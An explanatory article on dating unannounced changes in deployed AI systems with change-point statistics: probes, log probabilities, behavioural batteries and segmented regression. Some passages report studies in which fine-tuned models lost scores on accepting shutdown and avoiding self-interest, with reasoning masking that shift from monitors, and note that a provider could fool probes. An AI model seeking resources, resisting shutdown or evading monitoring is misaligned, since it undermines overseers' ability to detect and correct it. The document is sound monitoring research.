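# Dating an unrecorded change in a deployed AI system with change-point models

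## The problem: behaviour changed and nobody recorded when

Change-point analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates when a series of measurements changed. Outsiders can use it on any deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, whose behaviour they can measure but whose maintenance log they cannot read. When such a system starts refusing more requests or flattering its users less, the people who depend on it want to know which day the change happened, because test results from before that day no longer describe the system.

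The log matters because a deployed language model is more than its weights, the numbers that training produced. It also includes the serving software, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation) and often tools such as web search. An operator can change any of these and keep the product's name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts from the premise that a model that passes its safety tests on release day may not be the same model a month later.

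### What can change

The trigger is the unrecorded event that changed the system's behaviour. The first thing to suspect is an update, such as new weights, different serving software or an edited system prompt. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. Users noticed first, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) came out before xAI had explained anything. The company later said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process for such edits, according to the company statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

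Grok's users eventually got a timestamp, but Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) did not. In *Test Before You Deploy*, they report asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write a database function. Its code passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, which had some precedent, since Anthropic had acknowledged three bugs that affected the same model in 2025. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness in the model's answers could have produced the same failure.

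A system's measured behaviour can also shift because users change what they ask, even when the company changes nothing. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) sorts real English prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 into twelve periods. It then compares small models trained on the earlier prompts with models whose training data ran up to the later ones. One model, trained on the first four periods and not updated since, lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from four periods later and tied another 15%. The 53% is the share of comparisons it lost to a model trained on more recent prompts, not a 53% fall in quality. An operator who tracks average scores on live traffic could see a break of this kind and search for an update that never happened.

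Adding tools can also change a model's behaviour. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight downloadable models the same harmful requests with and without tools visible. Refusal rates fell in all eight when the tools were visible, even though the weights were unchanged and the instructions still asked for an ordinary conversational reply. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) describes a related pattern, in which broader web access was associated with more stereotyped answers. An operator who connects a chatbot to a calendar may therefore change how often it refuses dangerous requests, and have no reason to record the date as a safety event.

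Sometimes a record exists. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a system prompt update to GPT-5.2 Instant, meant to make it more conversational, under 22 January 2026. But a published record can still mislead by hours or days. In May 2025 Google announced that the name of its March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro now pointed to the May version. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a post on Google's forum, a developer reported that tests late on 7 May still reached the old version, although earlier tests had reached the new one. It therefore helps to distinguish the trigger from the break date (also called the change point), the time at which a monitored measure changes.

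### The model

Suppose somebody sends the system a battery, a fixed set of prompts scored in the same way each time, and notes the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. Each such result is a reading, and the time between two consecutive readings is a gap. Segmented regression fits one straight line to the readings before the break date and another to those after it:

y(t) = b0 + b1·t + I(t > τ)·[δ + γ(t − τ)] + noise

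Here y(t) is the reading at time t. The first two terms describe the old behaviour. b0 is the level at time zero, and b1 is the slope, the amount by which the measure was already rising or falling per day. τ (tau) is the break date. I(t > τ) is 0 up to the break date and 1 after it, so the terms in the square bracket apply only after the change. Of these, δ (delta) is the jump, a sudden change in level, and γ (gamma) is the kink, a change in slope, which multiplies the time since the break. Noise covers everything else that moves a reading, such as the randomness of the model's answers and the grader's mistakes.

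A system that refuses 90% of the battery with no trend has b0 = 90 and b1 = 0. If its refusal rate drops by 12 points on day 40 (δ = −12) and then rises by 0.2 points a day (γ = 0.2), the line is at 90 − 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 80% on day 50. If instead δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, there is no visible change on day 40, and the line falls gradually to 85% on day 50 and 80% on day 60. The word "kink" properly refers to this second pattern, a bend with no sudden drop, which is much harder to spot by eye.

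Public health researchers have used this equation for years under the name interrupted time series analysis. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, refitted it to 190 published series, estimating a starting level, a slope, and a change in each. They took the interruption time, τ, from each published article rather than estimating it. They could do this because 188 of the 200 studies in their sample examined an intervention, most often a policy change, and policies have recorded start dates. Once τ is known, the equation is linear in the other four coefficients, so ordinary regression can estimate them. Extending the first line past τ then estimates what would have happened without the interruption.

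When the trigger is unrecorded, τ is also unknown. Moving τ from Monday noon to Monday evening, with no reading in between, leaves every reading on the same side of the break. As long as the model allows a jump, δ can absorb the difference and the fit is exactly as good as before. A reading changes sides only when τ passes it, so the gaps between readings limit how precisely the change can be dated, however the model is fitted. The exception is when the analyst has grounds to assume a pure kink, because the point where the two lines cross can then fall inside a gap.

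### Did it change, when, and why

People who complain that a model "got worse last month" are usually claiming that something changed, that it changed at a certain time, and that a certain event caused it. Each claim needs different evidence. An early and much-cited comparison of two versions of ChatGPT's underlying models illustrates how evidence can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

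Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found strong evidence of change. On a set of opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. Some of that would happen anyway, since a language model does not always answer the same question the same way twice. So they ran each version against itself and found disagreement of 2.8% for March and 7.0% for June, both far below 27%. Kaplan treats this self-comparison as the closest published counterpart of a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged system and should show no difference beyond noise.

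Their best-known result concerns prime numbers. GPT-4 had to classify 1,000 integers as prime or composite, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Half the integers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, so its accuracy should be near 50%. Its average reply also shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. The model had stopped working through the steps that the prompt asked for, which is a change in behaviour even if its mathematical ability stayed the same.

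When did it happen? Put the two readings into the segmented model, with the first at time t1, the second at t2 and the break somewhere between them, and subtract:

y(t2) − y(t1) = b1(t2 − t1) + δ + γ(t2 − τ) + noise

The left side is −32.9 percentage points, and the right side has four unknowns even if the noise is negligible. A drop of 32.9 points on any day between the two dates would satisfy the equation. So would a steady decline of about 11 points a month, or a flat line until the middle of May followed by a steep fall. A slow decline is implausible because OpenAI released the two versions as distinct snapshots, but the two scores alone can't rule it out. Chen and colleagues did not claim to date the change, and they called "when and how" the updates happened opaque.

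Repeated measurements make a change easier to date. *ChatLog* (2023) reports a series of them for ChatGPT over the same year, and the scores appear to change in steps. On a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The service then seemed stable through April and May, and shifted again between June and July. These measurements cannot date the fall that Chen and colleagues found, which was in GPT-4's performance on prime numbers. But they do narrow each step in ChatGPT's scores to a window of about a month, and they fit poorly with a slow decline across the whole spring.

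Chen and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. This may connect several of the symptoms, but it doesn't identify what OpenAI did. Chishti and colleagues explain why outsiders often can't determine the cause. New weights, a modified safety policy, a change in the serving system and randomness can all produce the same observed difference, and providers seldom disclose enough to tell them apart.

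### An event between two checks

Medicine has long had a similar problem with dating the onset of disease. Huntington's disease, for example, is an inherited disorder of the nervous system whose onset is marked by severe motor impairment. Doctors see patients only at intervals, so if an examination on 10 January finds no onset and the next one, on 10 July, finds it, the disease began at some time in those six months. Statisticians call this interval censoring, which means that an event is known only to have happened between the last check that did not show it and the first that did. In *Joint analysis for multivariate longitudinal and event time data*, Zhan, Zheng and Zhang (2026) built a model for patients whose measurements change course at an onset that nobody observed directly.

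An extra visit in April would have narrowed the bracket, but a more thorough examination in July would not. Similarly, if somebody tests a model on 10 January and again on 10 July, a larger battery makes it more certain that the behaviour differs but still leaves six months of possible dates. A bracket also needs an earlier check that did not find the new behaviour. In August 2026 a writer found ChatGPT swearing unprompted, as had colleagues and Reddit users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* puts the start "in the last few days". Nobody there had been testing for swearing, so the early end of the bracket relies on memory.

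The analogy with the patient fails in two ways. A neurologist can usually tell at a visit whether onset has occurred, but a single noisy reading may not show whether it was taken before or after the change. Huntington's disease also persists between appointments, whereas Grok's episode lasted hours. Somebody who tested Grok every Sunday would have had one clean reading before the episode and another after it, and so no bracket for the change.

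A more recent study shows that even when a change is enormous, two tests may only place it somewhere between their dates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to users who drift into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second language model played the user in twenty-turn conversations, and a grader scored harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. The paper compares ChatGPT-5 results from mid-August and early October 2025, both collected from the same endpoint (an address at which a provider serves a model) under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

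The model behind the name had probably changed at some point within a period of about seven weeks. The August scores came from an earlier benchmarking project and the October scores from the new study, but a difference in testing is unlikely to explain the change because ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times. A faulty grader or a different simulated user would probably have affected its scores too.

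An update to ChatGPT may have triggered the change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that on 3 October the company replaced the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with one trained to respond better to people in distress. On OpenAI's own mental health test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, said that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the snapshot then in use in ChatGPT. The update fits the direction of the change and nearly fits the date, but "early October" could mean the 2nd or the 8th, and the update cannot explain the results if the tests ran before it. If the August tests ran before the 15th, there may also have been an earlier version change between the two sets of tests. Testing once more on 2 October would have helped date the change more than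 any number of extra conversations on the two original dates. If the reversal had already been visible that day, the 3 October update could not have caused it, and if not, the change would have been dated to within days of the update.

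## Choosing what to measure and how often

Nobody knew in advance that 2 October 2025 would be a useful day to test ChatGPT. Having a reading from just before an unrecorded change requires testing all the time, so the price of each test limits how often anybody can afford to run it. DailyBench, a public project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Each run cost only about 25 cents, but the total becomes expensive when testing has no planned end.

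Much cheaper measurements exist, but they reveal less. A sensitive probe is a tiny request, in one case the single letter "x", whose reply is useful only because it shifts when almost anything about the system changes. The probe can therefore show that something changed. A behavioural battery can show what changed, for example that the system now refuses fewer harmful requests, but it takes hundreds of full-length replies that a person or another model has to grade. The date will usually come from the probe, since only the probe is cheap enough to run every hour.

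### Comparing samples of replies

The obvious way to check for a change is to collect some replies now, collect more later, and test whether both batches could have come from the same system. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal procedure. They had a model continue 25 short Wikipedia passages about ten times each, and did the same with a reference version. Then they took pairs of continuations of the same passage and counted the positions at which both had the same token, the word or fragment of a word in which a language model reads and writes. If pairs from the same batch match more often than pairs from different batches, the batches probably came from different systems. Apart from a scaling factor, the measure is

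distance = (average matches within batch 1) + (average matches within batch 2) − 2 × (average matches across batches)

If continuations match at 12 of 50 positions within each batch but at 9 between batches, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The distance should be close to zero for an unchanged system.

With about 250 continuations in each sample, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time across several alterations, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save money. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. They used the published weights as the reference, but an earlier batch of continuations from the same endpoint can also serve as one.

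A large distance between two versions may mean very little for a user. On a set of programming problems, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how far the versions' accuracy differed. In one comparison, the distance was large but the difference in accuracy was small, because both versions failed almost every problem, one by writing plausible code that didn't work and the other by writing gibberish.

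Another of their results helps explain why tiny probes work. They fine-tuned a Llama model (trained it further) on computer code, then tested it on the Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A change made for one purpose can therefore affect replies on unrelated subjects, so a probe does not have to resemble what the provider changed.

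The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the service, but it compares that reply with many from the tester's own copy of the model, which nobody outside the company has if the model is closed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of style, such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. The study used 2,000 fictional reviews from each OpenAI model, which would be impractical to repeat every hour.

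### Log probability tracking

A language model writes each token by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then usually drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Most users see only the chosen token, but some services also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which carry far more information. If a token's probability falls from 82% to 78%, a handful of replies will probably look the same as before, but the log probability will fall from about −0.20 to −0.25.

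Chauvin and Le Merrer's group built a test on these numbers:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and store the log probabilities that come back. Repeat this several times to get a first batch, and again later to get a second.
2. Average the log probability of each token within each batch. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
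3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
4. Put the replies from both batches in one pile, deal them at random into two new batches, and recompute S. Do this many times. The share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose three tokens average −0.20, −2.10 and −4.00 in the first batch and −0.25, −1.95 and −3.90 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, so S = 0.10. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S at least that large, the p-value is 0.003, and the system has probably changed.

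The averaging and shuffling are needed because log probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed. A server processes each request in a batch with other people's, and successive requests may go to different chips. Both slightly alter the arithmetic, so a test that only checked whether today's numbers equal yesterday's would raise an alarm every day.

To find out how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five downloadable models. They fine-tuned some for between 1 and 512 steps, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The test reached an AUC of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC here is the probability that S is larger when an original is compared with an altered version than when it is compared with itself. On the same versions, model equality testing scored 0.670 and a set of 100 algebra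 questions scored 0.878.

The margin over the algebra questions is small, and the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in price is large. At the rates OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, sending "x" once an hour costs $0.14 a year, while the same schedule costs $146 for model equality testing and $332 for the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, though, and the benchmark used ten replies per side, so collecting a full second batch after a change would take ten hours.

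They also ran the probe in the field, on 189 endpoints from ten providers, every hour for more than four months. In a combined 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, using an alarm rule strict enough to ignore small shifts. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, where customers might think they know exactly what they are getting.

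Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. The researchers wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So 0.86 could be too high, if some of the alarms were false, or too low, because the rule ignored small changes.

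The figure of 0.86 changes a year is still useful as a base rate. If changes arrived at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of at least one change in a year and a 1.6% chance in any given week. But providers differed a lot. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint-year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year.

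The hourly schedule produced one very precise date almost by accident. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, requests for a single token from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to fail on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, because OpenAI had started to require a minimum of 16 tokens. This was a change to the request rules rather than to the models' behaviour, but it shows that hourly readings can place an unmistakable change within a one-hour window.

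The main drawback is that few services return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, 164 (23%) did. A provider could also recognise a stream of identical one-letter prompts and keep answering them with the old model.

### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from the reply alone. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), searches for border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

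It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The model gives every token a score. If the top two scores differ by d and the other tokens are far behind, the leading token comes up with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, d is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. Now let a small update push one score up by 0.01. At T = 1, p becomes 50.25%, and it would take hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At T = 0.001, d/T is 10 and p is 99.995%. A prompt that used to give two different answers now gives one.

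The probe depends on the tie. If one token leads by 2 points, it comes up practically every time at low temperature, both before and after the update, so the probe detects no change. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change if the top tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if one token leads.

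Rounding makes exact ties between the most likely first tokens more common than they would otherwise be, and noise from shared servers makes near-ties behave like ties. To find these border inputs, an auditor can send thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that do not always get the same first token. Chauvin and Lalanne's group found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and on 76% with 2,000.

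The method then sends five border inputs three times each per check. If an unchanged model picks evenly between two tokens, a prompt will return the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, and all five prompts will do so in about one check in a thousand. On altered models like those used to test log probability tracking, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, even at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

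The field trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change as persistent if the replies stayed close to the original pattern for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four. They found eight such changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. That is well above the 0.86 from log probabilities, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 5. The endpoints were also among the cheapest on the market, and those may not be the most stable. Because the rule requires four days on each side of a change, it would have missed Grok's problems one morning in May 2025.

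One of the eight has an explanation in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Together AI lists the replacement as part of the "same lineage". Its policy is to avoid automatic redirects when a new model behaves very differently, and to give customers two weeks to switch. Chauvin calls the replacement "entirely different" in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

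### What a probe leaves open

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "product drift" for cases like Together AI's, where the model behind a name is replaced or removed, and "version drift" for cases where a provider keeps the model but delivers it differently. Probes detect both but cannot distinguish between them.

The best evidence for this comes from an alarm that the provider explained. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, take a reading by sending 800 very short requests from a fixed set of prompts. In December 2025 their monitor flagged the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but as far as anyone knows the model had not changed.

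The fixed prompts used by Leshin and colleagues suit long series better than border inputs because they can stay the same throughout. Border inputs are specific to one version of one model, so a real change can make them useless, and the analyst then has to find new ones and start a new baseline. In Leshin and colleagues' trials with hourly readings, the monitor caught a new model, new serving software and lower-precision weights at the next reading, but took 18 readings to catch a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. An alarm can therefore come most of a day after the change, even with hourly checks.

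Some endpoints may not have a single date of change. In November 2025, nearly every reading of one model at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model was perfectly stable at Moonshot, its developer. A provider that spreads requests over different machines may always look slightly unstable.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test companies that resell access to other firms' models. They ask the model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, 250 times in all, which costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Models differ in which numbers they pick most often. For some models, however, a minor change of settings caused the test to fail even though the model was the same, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added tool. To learn whether a change affects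 the answers to important questions, somebody has to ask the system those questions.

### Behavioural batteries

Measuring a system's behavior carefully enough to date a change is hard, because a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 87% may only be chance. Kaplan, whose test battery appeared in October 2026, treats this as a calibration problem, like checking a laboratory scale before trusting it.

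The battery has 30 questions on self-interest, meaning whether the model takes opportunities to expand its own resources or access, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six paraphrases. The battery also includes 35 harmful requests, which have no paraphrases. A separate language model grades the replies, and the score is the percentage it labels aligned.

Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every model answered every question twice. An unchanged model's two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. Across 40 models and settings, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, to check that the score responded to a known change. For Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons step by step before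 it answers, training only on harmful answers lowered the self-interest score by 12 points compared with training on correct ones.

Monitoring a live service requires a slightly stricter null test. Kaplan's paired samples came from the same server, but readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points across different servers. Two runs a few minutes apart will miss this kind of variation, so it is better to take the null samples on different days, ideally from a downloaded model that nobody can update.

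Six wordings of one question produce similar answers, so 180 replies carry less information than 180 independent ones. In some of Kaplan's comparisons, this similarity tripled the variance, which leaves 180 replies with the information of about 60. An analyst who ignores the similarity will overestimate the precision of the readings and find breaks that never happened. The remedy is to treat each question, with all its paraphrases, as one unit when computing the error.

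From the standard error of a comparison, Kaplan calculates the smallest shift that the battery would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the detectable shift in self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and up to 10.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Detecting a 5-point shift in Llama would take 30 × (10.8/5)², or about 140 questions. The two models differ mostly because Qwen gives the aligned answer around 95% of the time and Llama around 63%, and scores near the end of a scale vary less. But a model at 95% has almost no room to improve, so an improvement could go unnoticed.

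A better grader would not help much, because the grader accounted for only 2 to 16% of the noise in these comparisons and the model's own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Keeping the grader the same matters far more, because its mistakes cancel only if it makes the same ones before and after the change. If the grader is a commercial model that its provider can update, an update to the grader will look like a change in the system under test.

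The questions and their order also have to stay the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same items to several chatbots every day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. When the order of the items changed, every model's scores jumped. In a single model, the jump would have looked like an update. The study could attribute the jumps to the new order because it was tracking several models, which are unlikely to have all changed on the same night.

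### Changes that leave the score flat

Before building the final battery, Kaplan ran a broader one that covered seven aspects of alignment. Training on harmful advice moved the overall score by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which looked like no change. Within that average, however, self-interest fell by about 18 points. The later test with new questions put the fall at 12, and some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick out a result for being large. Anyone who plotted only the overall score would have missed the change.

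*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports the same thing on a commercial service. It tested a Claude model under a name that, according to Anthropic, always refers to the same weights and configuration. One component of the model's bias halved between test dates while another did not change. So it is worth keeping a separate series for each aspect of behaviour, even though more series mean more false alarms.

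An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If an update makes a model refuse ten requests it used to answer and answer ten it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, differs between versions. If the battery in this example had 100 requests, that share would be 20%. The measure needs its own null test, because the same model can answer a request one day and refuse it the next. It also misses changes in the content of answers, so the paper recommends pairing it with a correctness score.

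Kaplan's most worrying result is that reasoning before answering kept a change in Qwen's weights from showing in its answers. When three-quarters of the medical answers in the training data were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, well within the noise. When Kaplan switched off reasoning and asked the same fine-tuned model the same questions, it scored 30.4 points lower than the model trained on correct advice. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid about four-fifths of the change.

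These were two small models that had been deliberately fine-tuned, so larger models may behave differently. But suppose a provider updates the weights on 1 March and shortens the model's reasoning on 1 May to save money. Scores on the battery could stay flat through March and April and break in May. The break would correctly date the change in behaviour, but it would come two months after the update that made that change possible.

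Providers seem to alter how much their models reason. In the Claude study, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June, and before all of them in the configuration the study later recovered. A monitor should therefore run the battery both with and without reasoning where the service allows it, and record whether the model reasoned each time. Even then, a flat series only limits how large a change could have occurred in the behaviours and settings tested, so it does not prove that the system is the same.

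### A workable schedule

A sensible schedule runs a small probe every hour and a larger battery less often, perhaps once a week. Kaplan's full set takes 395 replies per run, so weekly runs need about 20,000 replies a year, or twice that with reasoning both on and off. An hourly probe with the letter "x" needs 8,760 single tokens a year. Hourly probing also covers the whole day, which matters if a provider uses a lighter model at busy times.

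Running the battery weekly keeps the "before" reading no more than seven days old, and an extra run straight after the probe raises an alarm supplies the "after" reading. Running the battery only after alarms would save money, but the "before" reading would then be as old as the previous alarm, which could be more than a year at 0.86 changes a year.

Suppose the battery runs on Sunday, the probe shifts on Wednesday afternoon, and an extra battery run that evening finds refusals down by 12 points. The battery alone dates the change only to within those three days. The probe suggests Wednesday afternoon, if both detected the same event. A coincidence is unlikely, because at the average rate an unrelated change would appear in only 1.6% of weeks. On an endpoint like DeepInfra's, where the alarm went off at nearly every reading, the match in timing would not be evidence that both detected the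 same event.

Both tests should reach the system the same way users do. A probe of xAI's bare model through its developer interface, for instance, would probably have missed the May 2025 edit to the prompt of Grok on X. Fixed prompts also cannot detect a change in what users ask, so an operator who worries about that has to sample live traffic as well. If live scores shift while the probe and battery scores stay flat, a change in the users is the first explanation to consider.

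Finally, Kaplan recommends keeping every raw output, with the exact time, the settings and the model name that the service returned, so that a better grader can rescore old replies later. Stored outputs can also be checked for behaviour that nobody thought to measure. Anybody with a few months of stored daily replies from ChatGPT could have found when it started swearing by searching them for the first use of the f-word.

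## Fitting a segmented regression when the break date is unknown

After a few months of weekly battery runs, an analyst has a short list of scores and perhaps a suspicion that they fell. When nobody recorded the date of the change, the standard solution is to try every possible date, fit the regression as if each were the true one, and keep the date that fits best. Economists developed the method for shifts in economic data, and Bennedsen, Hillebrand and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating breakpoints between climate states in the Cenozoic Era*, used it to date climate transitions over 67 million years. For a single break it goes as follows:

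1. Plot the readings against time, and look for outliers, missing weeks and any trend that was there from the start.
2. Decide whether the model should allow a jump, a kink or both.
3. List the admissible dates, which are those that leave enough readings on each side to fit a line. A flat line needs only one reading. A sloping line passes exactly through any two readings, so it needs at least three to be tested at all.
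4. For each admissible date, fit the model by least squares. This means choosing the coefficients that minimise the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the fitted line.
5. Keep the date with the smallest squared error.

A grid search fits the regression at each trial break date and keeps the date with the best fit. If the break is a jump, every date between two consecutive readings gives the same fit, so the search needs only one trial date per gap. A year of hourly readings therefore needs fewer than 9,000 fits, which a computer can do quickly.

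The choice in step 2 can change the estimated date a lot. Ghosh and Maiti (2026), in *MSR-CP*, tested several methods on simulated series with a kink exactly halfway through. With 500 readings, a grid search for a kink put the break 50% of the way through on average. Pettitt's test, a popular method for detecting jumps, put it at 66%, which would be 16 days late in a 100-day series. More data did not help, because the test is designed to detect a different shape of change. The same mismatch seems to have affected the results for 60 years of monsoon rainfall in a West Bengal district, where the kink models dated the change to 1981 or 1982 and three jump methods gave 1966, 1969 and 1976.

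A jump is the natural first choice if the suspected cause is an update that reached everybody at once. A kink makes more sense if users are gradually changing what they ask. If the plot doesn't show clearly which shape fits better, the analyst can fit both and report both dates.

### Eight weekly pass rates

Suppose a coding assistant attempts 1,400 programming tasks every Sunday, and its pass rates over eight weeks are 81, 79, 80, 82, 74, 73, 75 and 74 per cent. The rates are roughly flat before and after a single drop, so the model has a jump and no slopes. Each trial break date splits the readings into two groups, and the best-fitting flat line for each group is its average.

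With no break, the average is 77.25 and the squared error is 91.5. With a break after the fourth reading, the averages are 80.5 and 74. The first four readings miss theirs by 0.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 1.5, which gives a squared error of 5. The last four miss by 0, −1, 1 and 0, which adds 2, for a total of 7. The other dates do much worse:

| Break after reading | Average before | Average after | Squared error |
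|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 77.25 | 77.25 | 91.5 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| 3 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 74.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 40.8 |
| 6 | 78.2 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| 7 | 77.7 | 74.0 | 79.4 |

So the estimate is a drop of 6.5 points at some time between the fourth Sunday and the fifth.

A steady decline of about 1.2 points a week, with no break, fits much worse than the jump, with a squared error of 34.3 compared with 7. Adding a separate slope on each side of the jump reduces the error only to 6, so there is no sign of a trend before or after it.

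The usual way to measure how much the break improves the fit is the F statistic, which divides the reduction in squared error by the noise that remains:

F = (91.5 − 7) / (7 / 6) ≈ 72

The 6 is the number of readings minus two, one for each average. The ordinary F table gives a p-value of about 0.00014, which is too small because nobody chose this date before seeing the data.

### Finding a kink with Muggeo's method

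Grid search can also date a kink, but the grid has to be finer than the spacing between readings, because the two lines can meet between readings. Vito Muggeo's *Estimating regression models with unknown break-points* (2003) describes a quicker method that turns the search into a short series of ordinary regressions.

The difficulty is that the kink term, γ(t − τ) after the break and zero before it, multiplies two unknowns and has a sharp corner at τ. Muggeo's solution is to guess a date, τ0, and approximate the term near the guess. In the notation of the segmented model, this amounts to fitting a jump and a kink at the guessed date:

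y(t) = b0 + b1·t + I(t > τ0)·[δ + γ(t − τ0)] + noise

With τ0 fixed, least squares can estimate everything else. A pure kink has no jump, so a fitted δ far from zero means that the guess was wrong, and the size of δ shows by how much. The next guess is

τ1 = τ0 − δ/γ

which is the point where the two fitted lines cross. The analyst repeats the fit with τ1 in place of τ0, and stops when the date no longer moves.

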